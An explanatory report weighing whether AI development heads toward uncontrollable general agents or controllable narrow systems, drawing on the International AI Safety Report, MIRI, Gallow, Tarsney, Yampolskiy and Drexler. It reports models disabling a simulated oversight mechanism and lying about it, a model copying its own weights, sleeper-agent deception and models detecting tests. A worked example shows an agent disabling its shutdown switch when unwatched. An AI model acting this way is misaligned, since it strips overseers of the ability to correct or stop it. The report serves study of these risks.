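# Will AI development lead to an uncontrollable general intelligence or to narrower, controllable systems?

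## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a letter, proving a theorem or writing a program. For most of the field's history, each system did one job. The leading systems of 2026 do many, and the companies that build them increasingly let them take actions as well as answer questions. Some researchers expect this to lead to a system with general abilities that nobody can direct or stop. Others expect people to stay in charge of general systems, or think that specialised systems will do most of the useful work, so that controlling general ones never becomes an acute problem. Much of the dispute concerns facts and forecasts, but some of it arises because "general", "agent" and "control" each cover a wide range of cases.

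### Narrow and general, tool and agent

A narrow system is competent in one bounded domain. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins but cannot play chess or draft an email. A general system is a single AI system competent across most kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones. The large models that run chatbots and coding assistants, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, come closest today.

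The line between narrow and general AI is less clear than the definitions suggest. The physicist Anthony Aguirre classes AlphaFold as narrow in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the newer AlphaFold 3 as "general-purpose" AI because researchers can adapt its model of many classes of molecule to many tasks, such as finding where a drug will bind. The report uses that term for any system that can perform a variety of tasks. Competence at most kinds of cognitive task is a much higher standard, and by that standard AlphaFold is narrow.

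Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on who acts. Tool AI, such as a chatbot that explains a contract to a lawyer, informs or assists a person, who decides what to do. An agent pursues an objective by choosing and taking actions over many steps. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read a company's code, edit the files, run the tests and revise its edits when the tests fail. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one.

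An AI agent can be narrow. A Waymo driverless taxi, for example, is an agent that only drives. A model can also change type. A chatbot becomes an agent when someone gives it a browser and permission to use it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools developers attach to it and the setting in which it runs.

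### Control and its loss

Control is the practical ability of people to direct, correct and stop a system. A legal right to switch a system off gives people little control if copies of it are running on computers that nobody can find, or if its operators don't know that anything is wrong. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An uncontrollable general intelligence is therefore a general, highly capable and autonomous system that people cannot control.

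Ordinary misbehaviour falls well short of this. An early version of one leading chatbot produced messages threatening a user with blackmail, which nobody had intended, but its developer could still change or withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues also exclude what they call passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that human control weakens without any system resisting it. A report summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* reviewed the existing definitions, found that they differ, and proposed three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A probability of "loss of control" therefore means little unless its author specifies which kind.

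### Three properties of AGI

Many companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which people often define as "human-level AI". In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre finds this definition unhelpful because people differ enormously in what they can do, and AI already far exceeds everyone at some tasks, such as rapid arithmetic, while trailing at others. He proposes that the letters stand for high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Under his definition, full AGI combines all three at levels that match or exceed the most capable people, while superintelligence substantially surpasses people in nearly all cognitive tasks. Aguirre also uses this definition in his policy proposals, which would place the heaviest restrictions on systems that combine the three properties.

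Placing real systems on these scales requires finer gradations, so this report uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six levels each for autonomy and generality. On autonomy, a system at A.1 performs a single automated task, one at A.3 does most of its work independently but needs human input for critical decisions, and one at A.5 does everything without oversight. On generality, a system at G.1 handles one speciality, such as a single game, one at G.3 succeeds across several different domains, and one at G.5 covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks. They have no scale for intelligence in Aguirre's sense, so the last column below describes it in words. The ratings for AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 are theirs. They did not rate AlphaFold or the 2026 coding agent, so this report applies their definitions to those two.

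| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | G.1 | Above the best human players |
| AlphaFold | A.1 | G.1 to G.2 | Beyond any unaided person at predicting protein structure |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot | A.2 | G.3 | Useful but unreliable on most subjects |
| A coding agent of late 2026 | A.3 to A.4 | G.3 to G.4 | Expert on many tasks with checkable answers, weaker on judgment |

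AlphaGo gets a higher autonomy rating than the chatbot because it chooses every move in a game by itself. This raises little concern because its moves affect only a Go board. Waymo's taxis rate higher still, at A.4, and operate in traffic, but they can only drive. Aguirre is concerned about systems that combine all three properties. In 2025 he wrote that existing systems lacked at least one of them: they were capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope.

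That description fits less well at the end of 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks of roughly 12 hours. The statistical uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test was nearly too easy for the model. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of the November results, adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

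Leading models now work as agents on software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but their judgment lags behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. Coding agents in 2026 are thus still well short of Aguirre's full AGI, but no longer because a single property is absent.

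### Four outcomes

The question combines three separate ones: whether general systems will arrive, whether they will act with much autonomy, and whether people can control them if they do. Answering these in order gives four possible outcomes rather than two.

- **Mainly narrow systems.** AI remains a collection of specialised programs, some of them far better than people at their own tasks.
- **General systems with little autonomy.** A single system can help with almost anything, but people make the decisions and take the actions.
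- **General agents under control.** General systems act on their own over long periods, and people can still direct, correct and stop them.
- **General agents out of control.** General systems act on their own, and people have no clear way to regain control.

Someone who thinks uncontrollable general intelligence is unlikely may expect general agents that stay under control, or general systems that seldom act unprompted, rather than narrow tools. These outcomes can also coexist. Waymo's taxis, for example, would keep driving whatever happened to general systems. A forecaster therefore has to classify each possible future by its most far-reaching development up to a stated date, so that the categories don't overlap. A future with even one general agent permanently beyond human control would count as uncontrollable general intelligence.

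The chance of that last outcome is a product of three probabilities:

P(general agents out of control) = P(general) × P(autonomous, given general) × P(uncontrolled, given general and autonomous)

The second and third terms are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing assuming that another is true. For example, a street is more likely to be wet when it is raining than on an arbitrary day. The formula follows from the rules of probability and is not controversial, but people disagree about the numbers to put in it. One hypothetical forecaster, A, gives the three terms 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, and another, B, gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

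| Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly narrow systems | 20% | 60% |
| General systems with little autonomy | 20% | 20% |
| General agents under control | 48% | 8% |
| General agents out of control | 12% | 12% |

A and B both put the probability of losing control of AI at 12%, but for different reasons. A thinks general agents are probably coming and probably manageable. B doubts they are coming but thinks loss of control is likely if they arrive. If general agents did arrive, A's probability of loss of control would rise to 20% and B's to 60%. A single probability doesn't show this difference, which determines how each should respond to news that AI agents have improved.

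Two mistakes are easy to make with the formula. One is to estimate the last term from experience with the systems people already use. That term concerns systems that are both general and autonomous, and a good record with chatbots or driverless taxis is only indirect evidence about those. The other is to choose a threshold that settles a term in advance. If "general" means Bengio and colleagues' general-purpose AI, the first term is already 1, because such systems exist. If it means Aguirre's full AGI, the term is lower and open to dispute. The threshold for autonomy matters just as much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that full autonomy, their level A.5, entails that the person in charge has lost control, so using it as the threshold makes the last term close to 1 by definition. The last term remains an open question at a level such as A.4, where a system acts alone in some circumstances and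 people keep oversight for the rest.

### How far experts disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest attempt so far to set out what specialists think about these matters. Governments asked for the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Bengio and colleagues write that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others consider such catastrophes implausible because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

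Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three conditions, all of which would have to hold for people to lose control of AI. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as carrying out long plans, evading oversight and blocking attempts to shut them down. They would also need a propensity to use those capabilities against human control, either because someone directed them to or because training had given them unintended goals. And people would have to deploy them where they could do serious harm. An agent that can rent computers and copy files has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Capabilities mostly affect the first two terms of the formula, while propensity mostly affects the last. Deployment affects both autonomy and control, since whoever sets an agent's permissions decides how much it may do alone.

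The laboratory evidence in the report is suggestive but limited. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another experiment, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But researchers set up these situations deliberately, and models that behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems show early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but at levels too low to cause it. They also describe alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, as an open scientific problem.

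Their assessment of current systems is more out of date than their account of the disagreement. It rests on evidence published before December 2025, when the length of task that agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months and long autonomous operation was, in their judgment, not yet feasible. The agents that METR tested in November 2026 were improving about twice as fast. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, said that AI behaviour that undermines control had become a major practical challenge for safety testing. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

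## The view that uncontrollable general intelligence is the default outcome

Some researchers think people will lose control of AI unless they do something drastic to prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, makes this case in *The Problem*, which it posted on its website in February 2025 after two decades of work on how to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Its argument rests on four claims: AI will not stop at human level, highly capable systems will pursue goals persistently, training will not give them the intended goals, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

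### From human level to a lethal goal

The evidence that AI won't stall at human level comes mostly from narrow systems. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any record of human games and surpassed every human player in three days. Machines also have a hardware advantage. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add processors far more easily than evolution could enlarge a skull that has to fit through the birth canal. MIRI also expects a feedback loop, in which AI gets better at improving AI. Of the four claims, the claim that AI won't stall at human level is the easiest to accept, at least for tasks with a clear score. It is less certain for work that depends on judgment, where current models still lag, and the history of Go provides little evidence of how fast that gap will close.

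MIRI illustrates persistence with the chess program Stockfish, which never eases up on a weak opponent and finds another plan when one fails. It does this without needing desires or feelings. A project that lasts for months runs into unforeseen obstacles, so finishing it takes both the skill to plan around them and a disposition to keep going. MIRI therefore regards solving long problems and pursuing goals as essentially the same thing, and adds that companies want such systems because they are worth money. However, Stockfish never tries to stop its user from closing the program, because its planning covers only the board. MIRI's argument depends on a system whose planning also covers the people around it, as a general agent's would.

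The argument depends most on its claim about training. MIRI acknowledges that persistence is good if the goals are good, so without this claim the rest of the argument describes a very capable helper. Engineers choose an algorithm that adjusts a modern model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. They don't write the model's goals, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what its goals are. This creates two problems. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal to train for. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt that goal, rather than one that merely coincided with it during training. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem, and its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. *Without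 fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues more generally that many different goals fit the same behaviour, so good behaviour in training doesn't establish which of them a system has.

MIRI argues that testing, which would normally catch such errors, can't be relied on here. No test can safely reproduce the situation that matters, in which a superintelligence has a real chance to take over, and a system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well until then. MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which a model hid instructions from its evaluators. The experiment shows that deception can get past testers, but because the researchers had put the instructions there themselves, it doesn't show that ordinary training produces deception.

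The evolution analogy also gives the argument less support than it needs. Unlike natural selection, developers can inspect what they produce and start again, at least until a system can resist them. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but holds that both arrive at simple solutions that are just good enough. Most of the argument depends on whether today's training methods will still work on systems that can outwit their testers, which nobody has yet been able to check.

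The last claim is that a mistake here would be fatal. A superintelligence could kill people without hating them, because they depend on air, water, food and land that it could put to other uses, and because they might build a rival to it. MIRI pictures it as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and so get through about two hundred years of thought every week. Experiments would slow them down, but they could plan carefully and run fewer. Trade would not protect people either. The law of comparative advantage implies that a stronger party can still gain by trading with a weaker one, but people stopped using most horses once cars did the work better.

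In a LessWrong comment on *The Problem*, a critic objects that it relies heavily on a very fast jump from near-human AI to superintelligence. The critic argues that if developers had three years to work on near-human systems first, it would be much harder to say whether a takeover was likely. Developers could learn from real failures in that time, and perhaps use the systems for safety research. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI for that work.

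### Why an agent might resist being switched off

This argument for expecting conflict doesn't depend on predicting an agent's particular goal. It relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in papers published in 2008 and 2012. MIRI has explained it with the example of an agent that has to fill a cauldron and so has a reason to stop people from pressing its suspend button.

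Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a software project by Friday, and the agent's only goal is to get the project finished. If nobody switches it off, it has a 95% chance of success. There is a 10% chance that staff will switch it off first, perhaps because they need the computers. The agent could disable the switch, but the time this takes would cut its chance of finishing by Friday to 94%. The table shows the chance that the project gets finished in three versions of the case.

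| Situation | Agent leaves the switch alone | Agent disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Week-long project, nobody watching | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.94 |
| Week-long project, staff have a 20% chance of catching any tampering and shutting the agent down | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.80 × 0.94 = 0.752 |
| Ten-minute project, 0.1% chance of a shutdown, nobody watching | 0.999 × 0.95 = 0.949 | 0.94 |

When nobody is watching the week-long project, the agent does better by disabling the switch, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The numbers would be the same if the project were designing a vaccine or counting blades of grass. Staying switched on is useful to the agent in every case, but it does better by leaving the switch alone if staff have more than about a 9% chance of catching it, or if the job is so short that a shutdown is very unlikely.

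In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow bases his criticism on this difference. He argues that power might be useful for most goals without most agents having good reason to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his own ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

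One reply is that acquiring power would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires. This answer works for a downside such as losing time the agent would rather spend on something else, but it works less well for the risk of getting caught, which falls as an agent becomes more skilful, whatever it wants. In the office case, a more capable agent might bring that risk below 9%.

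Gallow also tests instrumental convergence mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no bias toward any outcome, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. For any two options, her desires are equally likely to favour either one, so they are as likely to favour leaving a switch alone as disabling it. The result differs from the office case because Sia can care about anything, including the tampering itself, whereas the office agent cared only about the finished project.

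Biases do appear once Sia has more options or has to make a series of choices. Gallow finds that she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, or open up more choices later. The last of these biases comes closest to seeking power, but it isn't the same thing. Suppose Sia can take a safe exit, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. A bias toward more choices favours playing, because the safe exit leaves her with no further choices. In a comment beneath *Instrumental Convergence?*, an early draft of the paper, Gallow noted that the biases can also conflict. Plans for gaining power tend to open up more choices but also to leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

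The bias toward keeping its desires is more troubling, since an agent with that bias might resist being shut down for retraining. Gallow accepts this but doubts that the bias makes exterminating humanity likely. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), however, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea that they will. Tarsney measures an agent's power by which outcomes it can bring about, and with what probabilities. If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose it. Survival usually meets this test, because an agent that survives can normally do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. But most real choices involve trade-offs,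 and then no measure of power ranks every option correctly, because agents with different goals want different kinds of power. An agent that is content with almost any outcome wants to be able to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that likes only a few outcomes wants to be able to make those more likely.

According to Tarsney's analysis, the prediction from instrumental convergence is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal better than almost any alternative. In a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and costly, instrumental convergence may predict little. Forecasters therefore need to determine how far ahead of everyone else the leading AI system will be before they can make much use of instrumental convergence.

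These results weaken the argument that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to seek power. They weaken MIRI's version less, because it doesn't assume that goals are picked at random. MIRI expects developers to select for persistence on long projects and so produce something closer to the office agent than to Sia. Tarsney also remarks that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". But neither philosopher's analysis can establish which goals training will give AI systems, and Gallow concludes that finding out will take empirical work.

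### Yampolskiy's case that full control is impossible

MIRI thinks people could align a superintelligence, given enough time. But in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no one can ever fully control one. He gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops where it is, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under what he calls aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it infers that the passenger would benefit from exercise. The more the car relies on its own judgment, the better it can protect passengers from their bad orders, and the less they control it. Yampolskiy concludes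 that no system can guarantee both complete safety and complete control.

Yampolskiy also offers the paradox that an AI ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whatever it does. But no person could follow that order either, and the paradox doesn't prevent anyone from stopping or correcting the system a moment later. People can have practical control over a machine that cannot obey every conceivable order. Yampolskiy allows that a compromise between capability and control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. His deeper objection is that limited risk isn't good enough when a single failure could end humanity.

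In a podcast interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that guaranteeing safety would mean creating the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. If there is a 1% chance of an irrecoverable failure every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the total never reaches 2%. The paper uses language models to break interviews down into their premises, and compares Yampolskiy's with one given by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep such risks manageable. The two men agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive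 and whether people could recover from failures.

The most technical support for impossibility comes from the theory of computation. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is true of the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which Yampolskiy quotes, extends the result to harm. The proof has three steps:

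1. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T ever stops, harms people.
2. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm-checker would also reveal whether T stops.
3. Turing proved that no program can do that for every T, so no program can be a perfect harm-checker.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the point. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. Never producing harmful output is one such property.

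These theorems show that no procedure can check every program, but people can still check some programs. A program that only prints "hello" clearly halts, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by proposing to construct an AI from parts with proven properties and make sure that it always halts, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary AI after the fact. An ordinary neural network already halts each time it produces an output, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs.

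Testing every possible input is impractical, because an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly 10^301 possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output passes the check, but someone still has to write a check that recognises harm, which is a large part of the original problem.

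Agents make the problem harder. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, points out that a model that always halts may no longer do so when an agent runs it in a loop. A limit on the number of steps solves this, but a judge examining one output at a time could still approve a series of individually harmless steps with a harmful result.

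Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that people may be able to check a fixed system, but a truly general one would keep rewriting itself, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. A second AI can't solve this by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would be just as general and would need its own supervisor. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing, which he calls narrow. By that definition, a chatbot that can discuss any subject would count as narrow if its developer froze it before release. The theorem also still concerns every possible rewrite, and a developer could allow only the changes it had managed to check. This would mean sacrificing some capability, and Gumbau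 Mezquita regards such sacrifices as unavoidable.

Undecidability therefore gives little reason to expect control to fail. It does mean that developers can't guarantee control by building whatever works best and then running a universal safety test on it. Leading companies do build first and test afterwards, with tests that are far from universal. So the reply to the impossibility argument applies to AI that people could choose to build, but only partly to the AI they are building now.

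### The condition behind the 90% figure

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response, but MIRI doesn't consider catastrophe inevitable. It wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, in which governments track the relevant computer hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. MIRI thinks a ban in only the United States and a few allied countries wouldn't be enough, because a superintelligence would be just as deadly whoever built it. It also thinks a short pause wouldn't be enough, since alignment could take several generations of researchers.

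On this view, AI development will lead to an uncontrollable general intelligence unless governments change course, even if nobody wants that outcome. Cautious developers may stop when they see danger, but others can carry on, and the more an economy depends on AI, the more it costs to shut AI down. Weak regulation might only delay the outcome. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that dangerous abilities don't inherently require enormous data centres. A legal limit on computing power would therefore have to become stricter as algorithms improved.

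People who quote the 90% figure without its condition turn it into a different forecast. The overall probability also depends on whether governments act and how well their action works:

P(extinction) = P(no intervention) × P(extinction, given no intervention) + P(intervention) × P(extinction, given intervention)

Suppose the risk is 90% without intervention and 10% with it. Two people who agree on those figures can still reach different overall estimates if they disagree about how likely intervention is politically. Someone who gives intervention a 5% chance would put the overall risk at 86%, while someone who gives it a 50% chance would put the risk at 50%.

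Even as a conditional estimate, the figure requires great confidence. The previous section multiplied three probabilities: that general systems arrive, that they act with much autonomy, and that people cannot control them. If extinction comes through general agents out of control, each of these must be above 90%, or about 97% if all three are equal. Some of the experts whom MIRI quotes in support have given lower or much wider estimates. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once put the risk at 10% over 20 years and another time at more than 50%, and Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, gave a range from 10% to 90%. A reader who accepted every other step in the argument but gave training a 50% chance of producing the intended goals could put the risk of extinction at only about 50%.

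## The view that research practice limits which designs get built

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has long warned people against predicting what an AI would do by imagining themselves in its place. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), he pictured a map of all the minds that could exist. All humans fit in a tiny dot on it, because members of one sexually reproducing species can't differ much. The rest of the map includes AI systems that might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

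MIRI's critics accept that the design space, meaning the set of all AI systems that people could build, is enormous. But engineers start from existing systems and use methods that have worked before to build products that somebody wants. On this view, those habits confine development to a small part of the space, and the dangerous agents that MIRI describes may lie mostly outside it.

### What the size of the space shows

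Yudkowsky considered only minds that take a trillion bits or less to specify. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion of these, so a claim that all of them behave in some way has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them does has that many chances to be true. He concluded that people should resist generalising about all minds. Nobody can assume that a sufficiently intelligent system will be kind, or that it will be hostile.

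*Mind design space is wide*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, adds the corollary that even if most designs share some unwelcome property, a special design may lack it. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives some support both to people who hope to find a safe design and to people who fear the other designs.

The argument doesn't say how likely developers are to build a system with a given trait. That depends on how they choose:

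P(dangerous system) = the sum, over all dangerous designs, of P(developers build that design)

Suppose there are 100 possible designs, of which 99 are dangerous. The table shows what happens under four ways of choosing.

| How developers choose | Chance of a dangerous system |
|---|---|
| One developer picks a design at random | 99% |
| One developer uses a method that leads to the safe design 90% of the time | 10% |
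| One developer runs a test that rejects 90 of the dangerous designs, then picks at random from the 10 that pass | 90% |
| Ten developers choose independently, each with a 90% chance of the safe design | 65% that at least one is dangerous |

In the second case, the chance is 10% however many dangerous designs there are. In the third case, the number of dangerous designs matters again, because the developer can't tell the safe design from the nine dangerous ones that also passed the test. The last figure is 1 − 0.9^10. It would fall to 10% if all ten developers used the same method and so succeeded or failed together.

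Most of the disagreement is about whether AI development resembles the second case or the third.

### Counting arguments

A counting argument infers what is likely from the number of possibilities. The general form, according to *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The conclusion depends largely on that last condition, since a training method designed to produce Ys might be such a reason.

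In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked a version of the counting argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape or gain power. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed this version in a report. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, since nearly all goals would give it a reason to play along during training, while an AI that isn't scheming must have one of a much smaller set of goals. If training picked goals at random, it would usually produce schemers.

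Belrose and Pope replied that, by the same reasoning, neural networks shouldn't be able to learn. Suppose a developer trains a network on labelled photographs of cats and dogs, then shows it 100 new ones. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label the new photographs, and a large enough network could produce any of them while still labelling the old photographs perfectly. If all were equally likely, the network would get about 50 right. Trained networks do far better, because training strongly favours some patterns over others.

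One reply was that developers had to work for this success. Researchers spent years finding ways to avoid overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. Nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Some people who disagreed with parts of the essay still accepted that treating all goals as equally likely is a bad model of training.

An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues offers some support to each side. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. This mistake became much rarer when the coin's position varied in even a small share of the training levels. Training had favoured a simple goal that fitted the examples, but it favoured the intended goal once the examples distinguished between the two. The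 variation needed in this game was easy to identify, but it is much harder to give a system a realistic chance to seize power during training, which is why MIRI thinks varying the examples would fail in the case that matters most.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares MIRI's reasoning with the creationist argument that evolution is impossible because a working protein is so unlikely to form by chance. That argument fails because evolution modifies what already works. The proteins that let people see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so a small change is enough to get from one to the other. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from systems they can study and data that people produced, so they have a good chance of reaching another system that behaves acceptably.

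This is a strong objection to treating AI development as a random draw from all possible minds, and Gyges quotes passages in which Yudkowsky comes close to doing so. It is weaker against *The Problem*, which argues that training might not find the right goal because developers select systems by their behaviour, and many goals produce the same behaviour (the third case in the table). Gyges also allows that small steps could end very badly if researchers greatly misjudged how far they had gone or how well they understood their systems, a mistake MIRI expects them to make.

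### Drexler's AI services

Developers don't choose designs at random, but that doesn't settle which ones they will favour. The engineer Eric Drexler gives the fullest answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He predicted that superintelligent abilities would first come from a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a task for a person or another program. The report was partly a response to the idea that advanced AI must take the form of a single powerful agent.

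Yudkowsky pictured human minds as a tiny cluster among possible minds. Drexler allowed that this may be so, but added that minds are themselves a tiny cluster among possible intelligent systems, most of which nobody would think of as having a mind. This is again only a claim about how many kinds of system are possible. He bases his prediction about which will be built on a separate four-step argument about engineering.

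**Research and development produces systems for particular tasks.** Engineers choose a task, design and train a system to perform it, then test and release it. A program that translates languages doesn't need to be able to design AI. Each released version can be fixed, so its developers can test it extensively before anyone relies on it and later replace it with a better version.

**AI can speed up AI research without rewriting its own code.** If advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will also automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing chips, writing training algorithms and building benchmarks. By 2017, researchers were using AI to search for better neural network designs. Better AI would speed up research, which would produce better AI, much as a factory that makes better machine tools can use them to build the next generation of tools.

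**The ability to learn is separate from competence.** We use "intelligent" to describe both a child who learns quickly and an expert who knows how to do things. In people the two abilities usually go together, but an expert who could no longer form new memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. They can collect the experience of a million self-driving cars, train a new model on it in one place, and send every car a copy that doesn't change as it drives. Such a system can be highly competent without altering itself in ways that nobody has tested.

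Some services can develop new ones. If a hospital needs software for a task that no existing system performs, some services could interpret the request and suggest designs, while others build the system, look for flaws and monitor it in use. A collection of such services could then do anything a general system could, although no single service would need to be competent at everything.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator of technical and literary texts would need to know a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but its task is only to turn one text into another, and the task ends when the translation is finished. If developers train the system to be accurate and efficient, training penalizes any computation it uses for other projects. More knowledge makes it a better translator without giving it any use for money or power, so instrumental convergence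 has little effect in a task this short.

The example shows that broad knowledge needn't come with long-term goals, but it is less helpful for jobs such as running a company or defending a computer network, where an AI has to act repeatedly and respond to what other people do. Drexler argues that people can divide these jobs too. One system proposes several plans, others criticise them, a person chooses one, and further systems carry out limited parts of it. He argues that competition might force people to hand over split-second decisions, but that strategic decisions leave time to consider advice, and the stakes give people good reason to keep making these decisions themselves.

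Drexler acknowledged that AI services could still be dangerous. Criminals could use them, and companies could use them to make harmful and addictive products. Many services interacting might behave like a dangerous agent even though nobody designed one. People could also use services to build such an agent deliberately. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and because so many people want to build AGI, he expected that it "will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented."

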